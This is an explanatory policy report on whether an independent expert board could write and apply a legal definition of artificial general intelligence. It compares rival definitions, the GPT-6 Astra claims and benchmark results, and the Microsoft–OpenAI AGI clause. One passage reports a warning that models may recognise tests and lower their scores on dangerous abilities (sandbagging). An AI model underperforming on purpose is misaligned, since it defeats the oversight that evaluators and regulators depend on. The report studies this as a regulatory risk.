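# Can an independent expert board define artificial general intelligence for regulators?

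## The proposal, and why AGI is hard to define

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Unlike a chess engine, which only plays chess, an AGI could take on most of the mental work that people do. Researchers first used the phrase as shorthand for a distant goal. It now appears in contracts, company charters and policy proposals, some of which set out consequences for when a system qualifies as AGI, such as the end of a right or the start of a new duty.

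Experts disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). One proposed remedy is a standing board of independent specialists that would write a testable definition, test new systems against it and tell a regulator when one meets it. Whether this could work depends on what the board would have to do and why experts disagree.

### What a trigger is made of

A regulatory trigger is a condition in a law that brings duties or powers into force when something meets it. Triggers are common in tax law. For example, a business must register for sales tax once its turnover passes a set figure, without parliament voting on each business. Triggers have a similar appeal for AI because most AI systems need no special regime, and a trigger limits the heavy duties to the few that do.

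A trigger also lets a government decide in advance how to respond. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they act, but AI moves so fast that the evidence may come too late to use. A legislature that has already decided what follows from a finding loses less time when the finding comes. The argument for making AGI the trigger is that a system able to do most of what people can do could also do most of the harm they can do. A legislator who cannot list those harms in advance may prefer to regulate any system with such broad abilities.

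If a statute forbids anyone to release an AGI without a licence, its drafters have to define AGI. Someone then has to measure candidate systems, which involves choosing both the tests and what to test. The United Nations panel argues that evaluators should examine the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. Some body, not necessarily the laboratory that ran the tests, has to certify the result in a way that is legally binding. The result must have a legal consequence, which here is the need for a licence. Someone also has to have the power to revise the definition and the tests, and a rule has to determine whether revisions apply to systems that have already passed or failed.

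Any such trigger has five parts: definition, measurement, certification, consequence and revision. A gap in one can make the others ineffective. For example, if there is no certifier, each company is left to announce its own result, even when the definition is precise. A certifier that has no way to get the tests revised will eventually be using tests that every new system passes.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint on how to judge claims about AGI, proposes a similar audit. The audit covers who wrote a criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal, and who may revise it. For each of the five parts, it is also worth asking who has a material interest and who can appeal. For example, both the certifier and whoever picks the tests can have a stake in the outcome.

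The same preprint points out that a definition can serve different purposes, which conflict with each other, and proposals for a board tend to skip this. A definition for forecasters should follow a measurable trend. One meant to trigger protective action should do so early, even at the risk of false alarms. One meant to settle a dispute should give a yes or no on which independent evaluators would agree, and a false alarm there is a wrong verdict. Aguilera Briones chooses the last purpose because contracts and regulations respond to yes-or-no verdicts. A safety regulator might reasonably choose the early alarm. Either way, the board's instructions are incomplete unless they specify what will follow from its verdict.

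### Three jobs for a board

People who call for an expert board do not always have the same role in mind for it. The board could write the definition of AGI, verify a claim that a system meets a definition someone else wrote, or only advise, leaving both decisions to others.

Writing the definition carries the most power, because the wording largely decides which companies the duty applies to and when. Verifying that a system meets the definition requires access to the system and a definition precise enough to apply. Without one, the verifiers end up writing their own in private. Microsoft and OpenAI ran that risk when they agreed that experts would confirm the arrival of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they had not named the experts, the criteria or a definition. An advisory role is the easiest to set up and to ignore. The proposed board would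 write the definition and verify whether systems meet it, leaving the legal consequence to the regulator.

### Why the experts disagree

Machine intelligence was hard to define before the term AGI existed. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This is an early operational definition, meaning one stated as a procedure and a pass mark. According to Aguilera Briones, Turing made the change because thinking was hard to define. His test allows a verdict, but someone can accept that a machine passed and still deny that it thinks.

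Later researchers did not agree on a definition. A survey from about twenty years ago, which Aguilera Briones cites, collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the technical literature and could group them only loosely. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in one of the leading models of the day. According to the preprint, the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

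AGI is hard to define largely because existing definitions measure different things. Some measure performance on tasks. Others measure economic value, by whether a system could do most paid work at least as well as people do. Others compare a system with the range of human mental abilities; the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* quotes one that requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Still others measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and give little credit for what it already knows. Better data will not resolve these differences, because the disagreement is about what to measure.

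Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, against five of these definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance definition. It failed under the human-abilities definition, the learning definition, and one that ranks systems by capability level. The result under the economic definition was undecided because there was too little evidence about whether the systems could replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges in the preprint that independent scorers have not yet tried the method. Newer models have also been released since, but the definitions could still give conflicting results for the same system because they have different requirements for AGI.

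A single definition can leave nearly as much open. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* attributes part of the problem to machines having different strengths and weaknesses from ours, so the choice of tasks can decide the result. Definitions also differ on whether AGI must act independently. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. A system that beat every human expert but worked only on request and could not edit its own code would fail that definition but meet several of the others.

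People also confuse how general a system is with how good it is. George Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees these as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, so on this view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has been using OpenAI's new model, Astra, and finds that it does what he could already do, only faster, and lacks a creative spark. The three are discussing the same line of machines but disagree about which qualities make a system AGI.

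The word "intelligence" has a value judgement built in, because calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly rates it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such words "essentially contested concepts" and found them in politics, art and morality. Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply them, without anyone necessarily being confused, because evidence can settle only the descriptive part. Aguilera Briones finds several of the features Gallie listed in "intelligence": it expresses a value judgement, it has many components, new cases can change its use, and the rival parties know that it is contested and exploit the fact. The preprint leaves open whether the word meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the rivals agree on a model case. The partial fit is enough to support the preprint's prediction that more evidence about what AI can do will not, by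 itself, end the argument.

The prediction is plausible, but it weakens the case for a board less than it might seem to. Laws often set a clear threshold for a concept people dispute. People disagree about what maturity is, yet most countries make everyone an adult at eighteen, even though no one supposes that the birthday itself changes anything. The rule works because anyone can check it and because people accept the legislature's right to set it. A board would likewise need a definition of AGI that anyone can check and public acceptance of its right to set one, neither of which requires philosophers to agree.

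### The case for a board

Legislatures move more slowly than AI develops. The United Nations panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that traditional policymaking has not kept pace. The panel also reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A pass mark written into a statute could be out of date before its first scheduled review. A standing board could replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote, and it could keep specialists on hand, whom the panel says most governments do not have on staff.

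The stronger argument for an independent board is probably that companies have a stake in the verdict. A finding of AGI can move a company's valuation and hasten or delay regulation, so the same company might want to claim AGI to investors and deny it to a regulator. Developers also currently hold most of the evidence. According to the United Nations panel, they set their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. They largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Fortune (2024) quoted the AI researcher Michael Cohen as saying that "governments only know what these companies decide to tell them." A board with a right to see the evidence would change that, even if its definition of AGI were mediocre.

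A board's definition would also help courts. If a statute used the term "AGI" without defining it, a judge would hear expert witnesses for each side, each citing a respectable published definition that favoured their client. With a board's definition and finding on the record, the judge could ask whether the board had followed its own procedure, which courts know how to assess.

### The case against

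The board would have to settle some questions that expertise does not answer, such as whether an AGI must set its own goals, whether it should match the median adult or a specialist in each field, and how many false alarms are acceptable for one early warning. The answers determine who carries a legal burden and from what date, and in most democracies people expect to be able to vote out whoever decides such things. A board that answered these questions in the form of a test score would be making policy while calling it measurement. On this point, Aguilera Briones draws on an idea from the sociology of statistics, that people trust numbers partly because the judgement that went into them is hidden.

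Independence from the companies does not solve this problem, because a ministry or a single profession can also capture a definition. The preprint proposes requiring that any definition come with public reasons, plural representation and review by a court or administrative body. These conditions are sensible, but they take time, and consultation delays a board that was meant to act quickly.

The other objection is that AI abilities are uneven, so a single yes-or-no line fits them badly. The United Nations panel reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be among the most secure in the world. Developers restricted access to such models because of what they could do to software, and nobody first had to decide whether the models were generally intelligent. The panel also reports that machine translation from Tigrinya,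 a language with seven to nine million speakers, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". If AGI must match people across the board, a weakness like that could keep a system below the line when it was already dangerous in some other way, and a formal finding of "not AGI" might reassure people who ought to be worried. If strong scores can make up for weak ones, a system would cross the line sooner, but crossing it would reveal little about any particular danger.

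A model's abilities are also hard to measure, however the definition is worded. The United Nations panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could then lower their scores on dangerous abilities, either on a developer's instruction or by themselves. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have a reason to encourage this behaviour, known as sandbagging, so a board would need much deeper access to the model than a set of test questions gives.

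### The United Nations and the calls for an AGI panel

Some campaigners want the expert body to be international. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a nonprofit that is not a UN organ, set up a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI in 2025. Fair Observer's *The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece supporting that group, lists its requests: a global observatory, international certification, an agency dedicated to AGI and an emergency session of the General Assembly. Certification is the closest of these to the proposed board.

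Certification would also depend heavily on how AGI is defined. The piece describes AGI as a system that will solve novel problems, rewrite its own code and pursue goals beyond human control. The last two features are not part of the well-educated-adult definition, so a certifier using one definition could clear a system that a certifier using the other would stop.

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but it has a different job. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations website, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from any government. The United States opposed the panel's creation. Fair Observer argues that the panel's mandate is too broad and overlooks AGI. It calls on the Secretary-General to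 make AGI the panel's main focus, send the AGI group's report to all parties, and have Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, start a working group on AGI.

This panel has only the advisory job of the three. It reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field, and its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The United Nations' *AI explained* calls the role "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel does not certify anything, and its conclusions do not trigger any duties. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

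The preliminary report does not define AGI. Its main text mentions the term only once, when it notes that the meaning of "AI" has shifted from symbolic programs to machine learning and "sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". Its working category is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. That category is enough for a body that surveys evidence, but it gives regulators no threshold for deciding whether a system is AGI.

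The panel did have to define AI, and two weeks later its wording was in dispute. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's description with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that serve "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The EU's AI Act still refers to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, while the UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that the definition now leaves out the people who build these systems, and that a text meant to be neutral has taken a political side. This may be overstated, since, as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report blames design and deployment decisions for much of the harm. The dispute arose even though no law attached any duty to the panel's description.

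## Rival definitions applied to one model: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two well-known executives said AGI was here. Neither explained what they meant by AGI. Researchers, analysts and critics judged the model by their own definitions, and they disagreed. A board would face the same disagreement the first time a company made such a claim.

### The September claims

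Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap" at the launch briefing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said people could eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, though it did rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating none of its earlier models had received.

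Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X, writing that "AGI has arrived," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Huang promised 400,000 more, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

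Huang had already declared AGI in March, under a different test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that Huang said AGI was already here. On an earnings call in August, according to TechSpot, he called the AGI milestone senseless. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar test. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until someone sees it happen.

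Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since more demand for models like Astra means more demand for Nvidia's chips. That does not make his claim false, but it is a reason to want evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes a reply in which Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

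Brockman also told reporters that the US government had asked for no changes after reviewing the model. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the review framework he was describing is voluntary and expressly disclaims any power to approve a model in advance. Even a binding review would not have settled whether Astra was AGI unless the reviewers already had a definition of the term.

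A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, responded to the two executives' statements. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so the society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These range from Turing's imitation game to the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid for. Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed abilities, and for Turing's game the society used evidence from earlier GPT models.

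The scores OpenAI did report are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. A board would need a similar rule about which system a claim covers.

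### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by a team at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Because the comparison is with people who already have the skill, a "competent" translation program has to match the median translator, which is much harder than outperforming half the population.

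The other axis is breadth, which is either narrow or general. A chess engine is superhuman but narrow. A general system has to reach its level across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Aguilera Briones recounts that the framework placed the leading language models at "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the stage that best matches what people had previously meant by AGI.

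The grid is useful to a regulator because a law could require notification at one level and a licence at the next, instead of basing every requirement on a single verdict. The framework also grades autonomy separately, so a model that works only on request can still rank highly. Other definitions leave open whether such a model would qualify.

DeepMind's definition is less useful as a test because the team described what a good set of benchmarks should look like but did not assemble one. Suppose a model outperforms 95% of programmers but only 30% of bookkeepers. Whether it counts as "competent" and general depends on which tasks the benchmarks include and how many it has to pass.

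The percentiles also require human data. Astra completed 57.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, but that score can't be converted to a percentile until skilled people have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. Collecting that data for hundreds of occupations would be slow and expensive, and much of it would need redoing whenever the tasks changed. Under the framework, a model in use may also perform below its potential level because users don't know how to draw out what it can do.

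### Ten abilities and their average

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, published the definition that the "well-educated adult" standard comes from. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results.

The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The paper gave 27% to GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Both models are now well behind the leaders, so their scores are mainly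 of historical interest.

The total is an average, so it can hide large gaps in individual abilities. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth scores (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%. If the missing ability is storing memories, that model would start each working day with no knowledge of the day before. A model with 90% on every ability would get the same total but be far more useful as a colleague.

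The definition itself doesn't have this problem, because each ability counts for at most 10%, so a model reaches 100% only with full marks on all ten. The problem returns if someone sets a lower pass mark, as a regulator might to act early. With a pass mark of 90%, the model that remembers nothing would be an AGI. Even at 95%, a model could pass with half marks on one ability.

A board could stop strong scores from offsetting weak ones in several ways. It could take the lowest of the ten scores as the result, which would give the forgetful model zero. Or it could use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. A single zero makes the result zero, and a very low score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. With nine abilities at 100% and one at 10%, the ordinary average is 91%, the geometric mean is about 79% and the lowest score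 is 10%. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income, to a geometric mean in 2010 for much the same reason. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary average but require a minimum on each ability, for example an average of 90% with nothing below 70%.

Under the stricter formulas, a single ability can determine the overall score. A deaf adult who excelled at every other ability would score zero for hearing, and therefore zero overall under both the lowest-score rule and the geometric mean, though nobody would say that person lacked general intelligence. A board would have to decide which abilities are essential before it could choose a formula, and psychology has no settled answer to that question.

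It is also unclear whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines, as Aguilera Briones points out. In people, a large vocabulary tends to go with good reasoning, so a vocabulary test also gives some evidence of reasoning ability. A language model can have an enormous vocabulary from its training text and still reason badly. The tests are easy to repeat, which makes them attractive to a regulator, but repeatable results can still mislead.

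### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills on tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how well it performs. If two people reach the same standard in a new language, one after ten lessons and the other after a hundred, they would score the same on a performance test, but by Chollet's definition the quicker learner has shown more intelligence. Passing an exam is likewise little evidence of a model's intelligence if it trained on thousands of similar exams.

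ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, turns this view into tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan a route to the goal. The games rely only on basic knowledge that practically everyone has, so memorized information should be of little use to a model.

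Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. This baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who gave up. People can solve all of the games, but when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

Six months later Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Under the more favourable conditions it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

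This is impressive, but counting actions measures only one kind of efficiency, which is how much experience of the game a player needed. It leaves out the cost of running the model and how much text it was trained on, the latter being Joscha Bach's complaint about current systems. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's full test runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. A board that adopted Chollet's definition would have to specify which of these resources a system must use as efficiently as a person does.

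### How the harness changed the score

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes largely from the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can see, use and remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. It also condenses long sessions (a technique called compaction) so the model can keep using its earlier work.

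The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at "high", two settings lower. The effect of the harness looks larger when the settings match. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter, and at "low" it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

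TNW found that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW acknowledged making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI had argued for the more generous conditions in July, before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning between moves and turning on compaction tripled its scores. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument was reasonable. People do not forget their train of thought after every move, and customers can have these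 features switched on. Similar settings tripled Sol's score without bringing it close to the maximum, which also suggests that the adapter alone does not account for Astra's score.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a customer would get. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. The United Nations panel's advice to test the deployed system, including its tools, would favour the adapter. If a board set a pass mark of 90% without naming the harness, Astra would pass with the adapter and fail on the Standard harness, and OpenAI could cite whichever result suited it. A company that wanted to avoid the AGI label could ask for the Standard harness.

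ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even on the higher score. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a top score would not prove AGI. The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, while the real world is far more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize describes the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and is already considering what the next version should test, including self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

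Each time models master a version of its test, ARC Prize builds a harder one. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it would be awkward in law, because a high score never settles whether a model is AGI. A statute would need to specify which version counts and what score is enough, and ARC Prize has declined to do this for any version. ARC Prize is also not entirely separate from the companies it tests. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it "the best model we’ve ever tested". The praise matches ARC Prize's own analysis, but a statutory board would probably have to forbid its members from appearing in a company's publicity.

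### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the bet's ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

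The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making the "well-educated adult" standard tangible, but parts of it are much harder than the ten-ability definition. Very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and it criticises Marcus for moving to them after helping to develop the ten-ability definition. However, the list predates that definition, so Marcus did not invent it to disqualify Astra.

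When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, that it would be good to see whether the model could make progress on any of the ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at one. This was his early reaction, and the judges have until the end of 2027 to rule.

The bet is informal, but it has features that the September claims lacked. An optimist and a sceptic agreed on the terms before either knew the outcome, named someone else to decide, and set a deadline and a consequence. Its weakness is the wording, because judges must rely on their own taste to decide what counts as "Oscar-calibre". The pass mark of eight also means that a system could fail any two tasks outright and Brundage would still win.

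### Which definitions Astra meets

Forrester says GPT-6 Astra is AGI, though the model only just reaches "competent", the lowest of the firm's four stages. In August 2025 Forrester defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra wrote its own software tools to solve unfamiliar games, but it did not retain what it learned after the session, and Forrester calls its collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester followed good practice by writing the criteria a year in advance, but it also scored the model itself and advises clients on what to do about the result. The "competent" stage also requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which many people would not call general.

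An economic definition needs different evidence. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benchmark scores do not show whether a model can do most jobs, and employers may take years to adopt one that can. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Roytburg that interest rates would be an early sign. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, so if investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates are not near that level, and they hardly changed when Astra was released.

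No laboratory can easily rig Halperin's interest-rate test. But the test measures what investors expect the economy to do, and they could be wrong, or could expect law and habit to limit the economic effect of a very capable system. Many other things also move interest rates. Current rates are some evidence against an imminent economic transformation, but they don't help much in judging whether Astra could do a particular job.

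The table separates verdicts that people have published from inferences based on the evidence about Astra.

| Definition or test | Does Astra qualify? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's criteria | Yes, at the lowest stage | Published: Forrester |
| Generality through language | Yes, as earlier language models did | Published: Agüera y Arcas, in Musser |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Not established | Published: ARC Prize does not claim it |
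| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not so far | Published: Marcus's early view; the judges have not ruled |
| Billion-dollar company | Undetermined | Published: Luria, in Roytburg |
| "Competent AGI" in Levels of AGI | Undetermined | Inference: no agreed tasks or human percentiles |
| Ten abilities at 100% | Probably not | Inference: learning does not outlast a session |
| OpenAI's charter | Undetermined | Inference: no broad evidence on replacing workers |

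The firmest of the three inferences is that Astra probably does not meet the ten-abilities definition. A system that cannot keep what it has learned should score badly on storing long-term memories, and one poor score keeps the total below 100%. A product that gave Astra a lasting memory could change this result without any change to the model. Halperin also told Roytburg that current models are not AGI by the well-educated-adult standard, and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. Because the anecdote involves a different model, it is weak evidence about Astra.

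### Grading the definitions

Since the answer depends on the definition, a board would need a way to compare definitions before adopting one. Aguilera Briones designed a framework for this, DAF-AGI, with five criteria. The first is whether competent people could run the test and agree on the result. The other four are whether the definition requires breadth, specifies how far an AGI must act on its own, states the standard of comparison precisely, and keeps its meaning over time. Each definition gets a high, partial or low mark on each criterion. The framework gives no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose.

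No definition earned high marks on all five criteria. The ten-ability definition and Chollet's did best, with high marks for testability, breadth and the standard of comparison. Levels of AGI did well on breadth and autonomy but only partly met the other three criteria, mainly because it lacks a finished test. The economic definition got partial marks on all five. The performance definition, under which AGI is a system that beats people at many mental tasks, got one partial mark and four low ones.

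Those low marks help explain why only the performance definition supported the claim that AGI had already arrived. Whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks, even after seeing what the model does well. Brockman and Huang left even more open in September, since they did not say which kind of definition they meant.

The framework's audit of who controls each definition shows problems even with the better-scoring ones. Google DeepMind wrote Levels of AGI and has an interest in where its own models rank. A Definition of AGI, the ten-ability paper, reports tests run by its own team, and a company that disputes its score has nowhere to appeal. ARC Prize publishes its rules and discloses its prize money, but it also designs the tasks and decides when to replace them. OpenAI's charter does not name anyone to certify that a system has met its definition. An independent board could help most by separating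 the roles of defining AGI, testing models, certifying results and hearing appeals, which would not require a new definition.

The grades are provisional because one person did all the scoring, and some of the evidence behind the verdicts is out of date. The finding that AI had not met Chollet's definition relied on ARC-AGI-2, on which the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Astra has since scored 99.9% on its successor with the adapter. Anyone arguing that Astra is not AGI under Chollet's definition now has to rely on ARC Prize's argument that the games are too limited to prove AGI, or on the lower score from the Standard harness.

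## A contract that relied on an expert panel: Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, payments and legal rights under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. At first, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had. The companies later added a profit test, then a panel of independent experts, and in April 2026 they stopped linking their payments to AGI. The panel closely resembled the verifying half of the proposed board, because its experts would have had to decide whether a real system was AGI, with large sums depending on their answer.

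### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition explained the organisation's mission, and nobody had to apply it to a particular system. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote *The OpenAI Mission*, which used the phrase "automated systems" instead. A model that works only on request might be automated without being highly autonomous.

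Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The plan covered only technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

In the same announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. This standard differs from the charter's, because a system could outperform ordinary workers at most paid jobs without being a world expert in anything.

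The 2019 contract used the charter's definition almost word for word. The public learned this in 2026, when the contract was an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Musk, an early donor, argues that OpenAI's leaders deceived him (Fortune, 2025). The court did not have to apply the definition. The Information reports that the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI.

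Anyone who had to apply the definition would have struggled. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the charter does not specify whether physical work counts. The standard also shifts as AI improves. If software translates documents for almost nothing, the price of translation falls, and translation becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work.

Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, but risked losing it if OpenAI's board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by interpreting a vague phrase.

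### The $100 billion test

In 2023, the companies reportedly made the phrase more concrete in an undisclosed agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this account from a December 2024 report by The Information, which was based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

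The profit test was added to the charter's definition and did not replace it, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. If so, a system had to meet both conditions, and the profit test could only delay a finding of AGI. The delay might have been long, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

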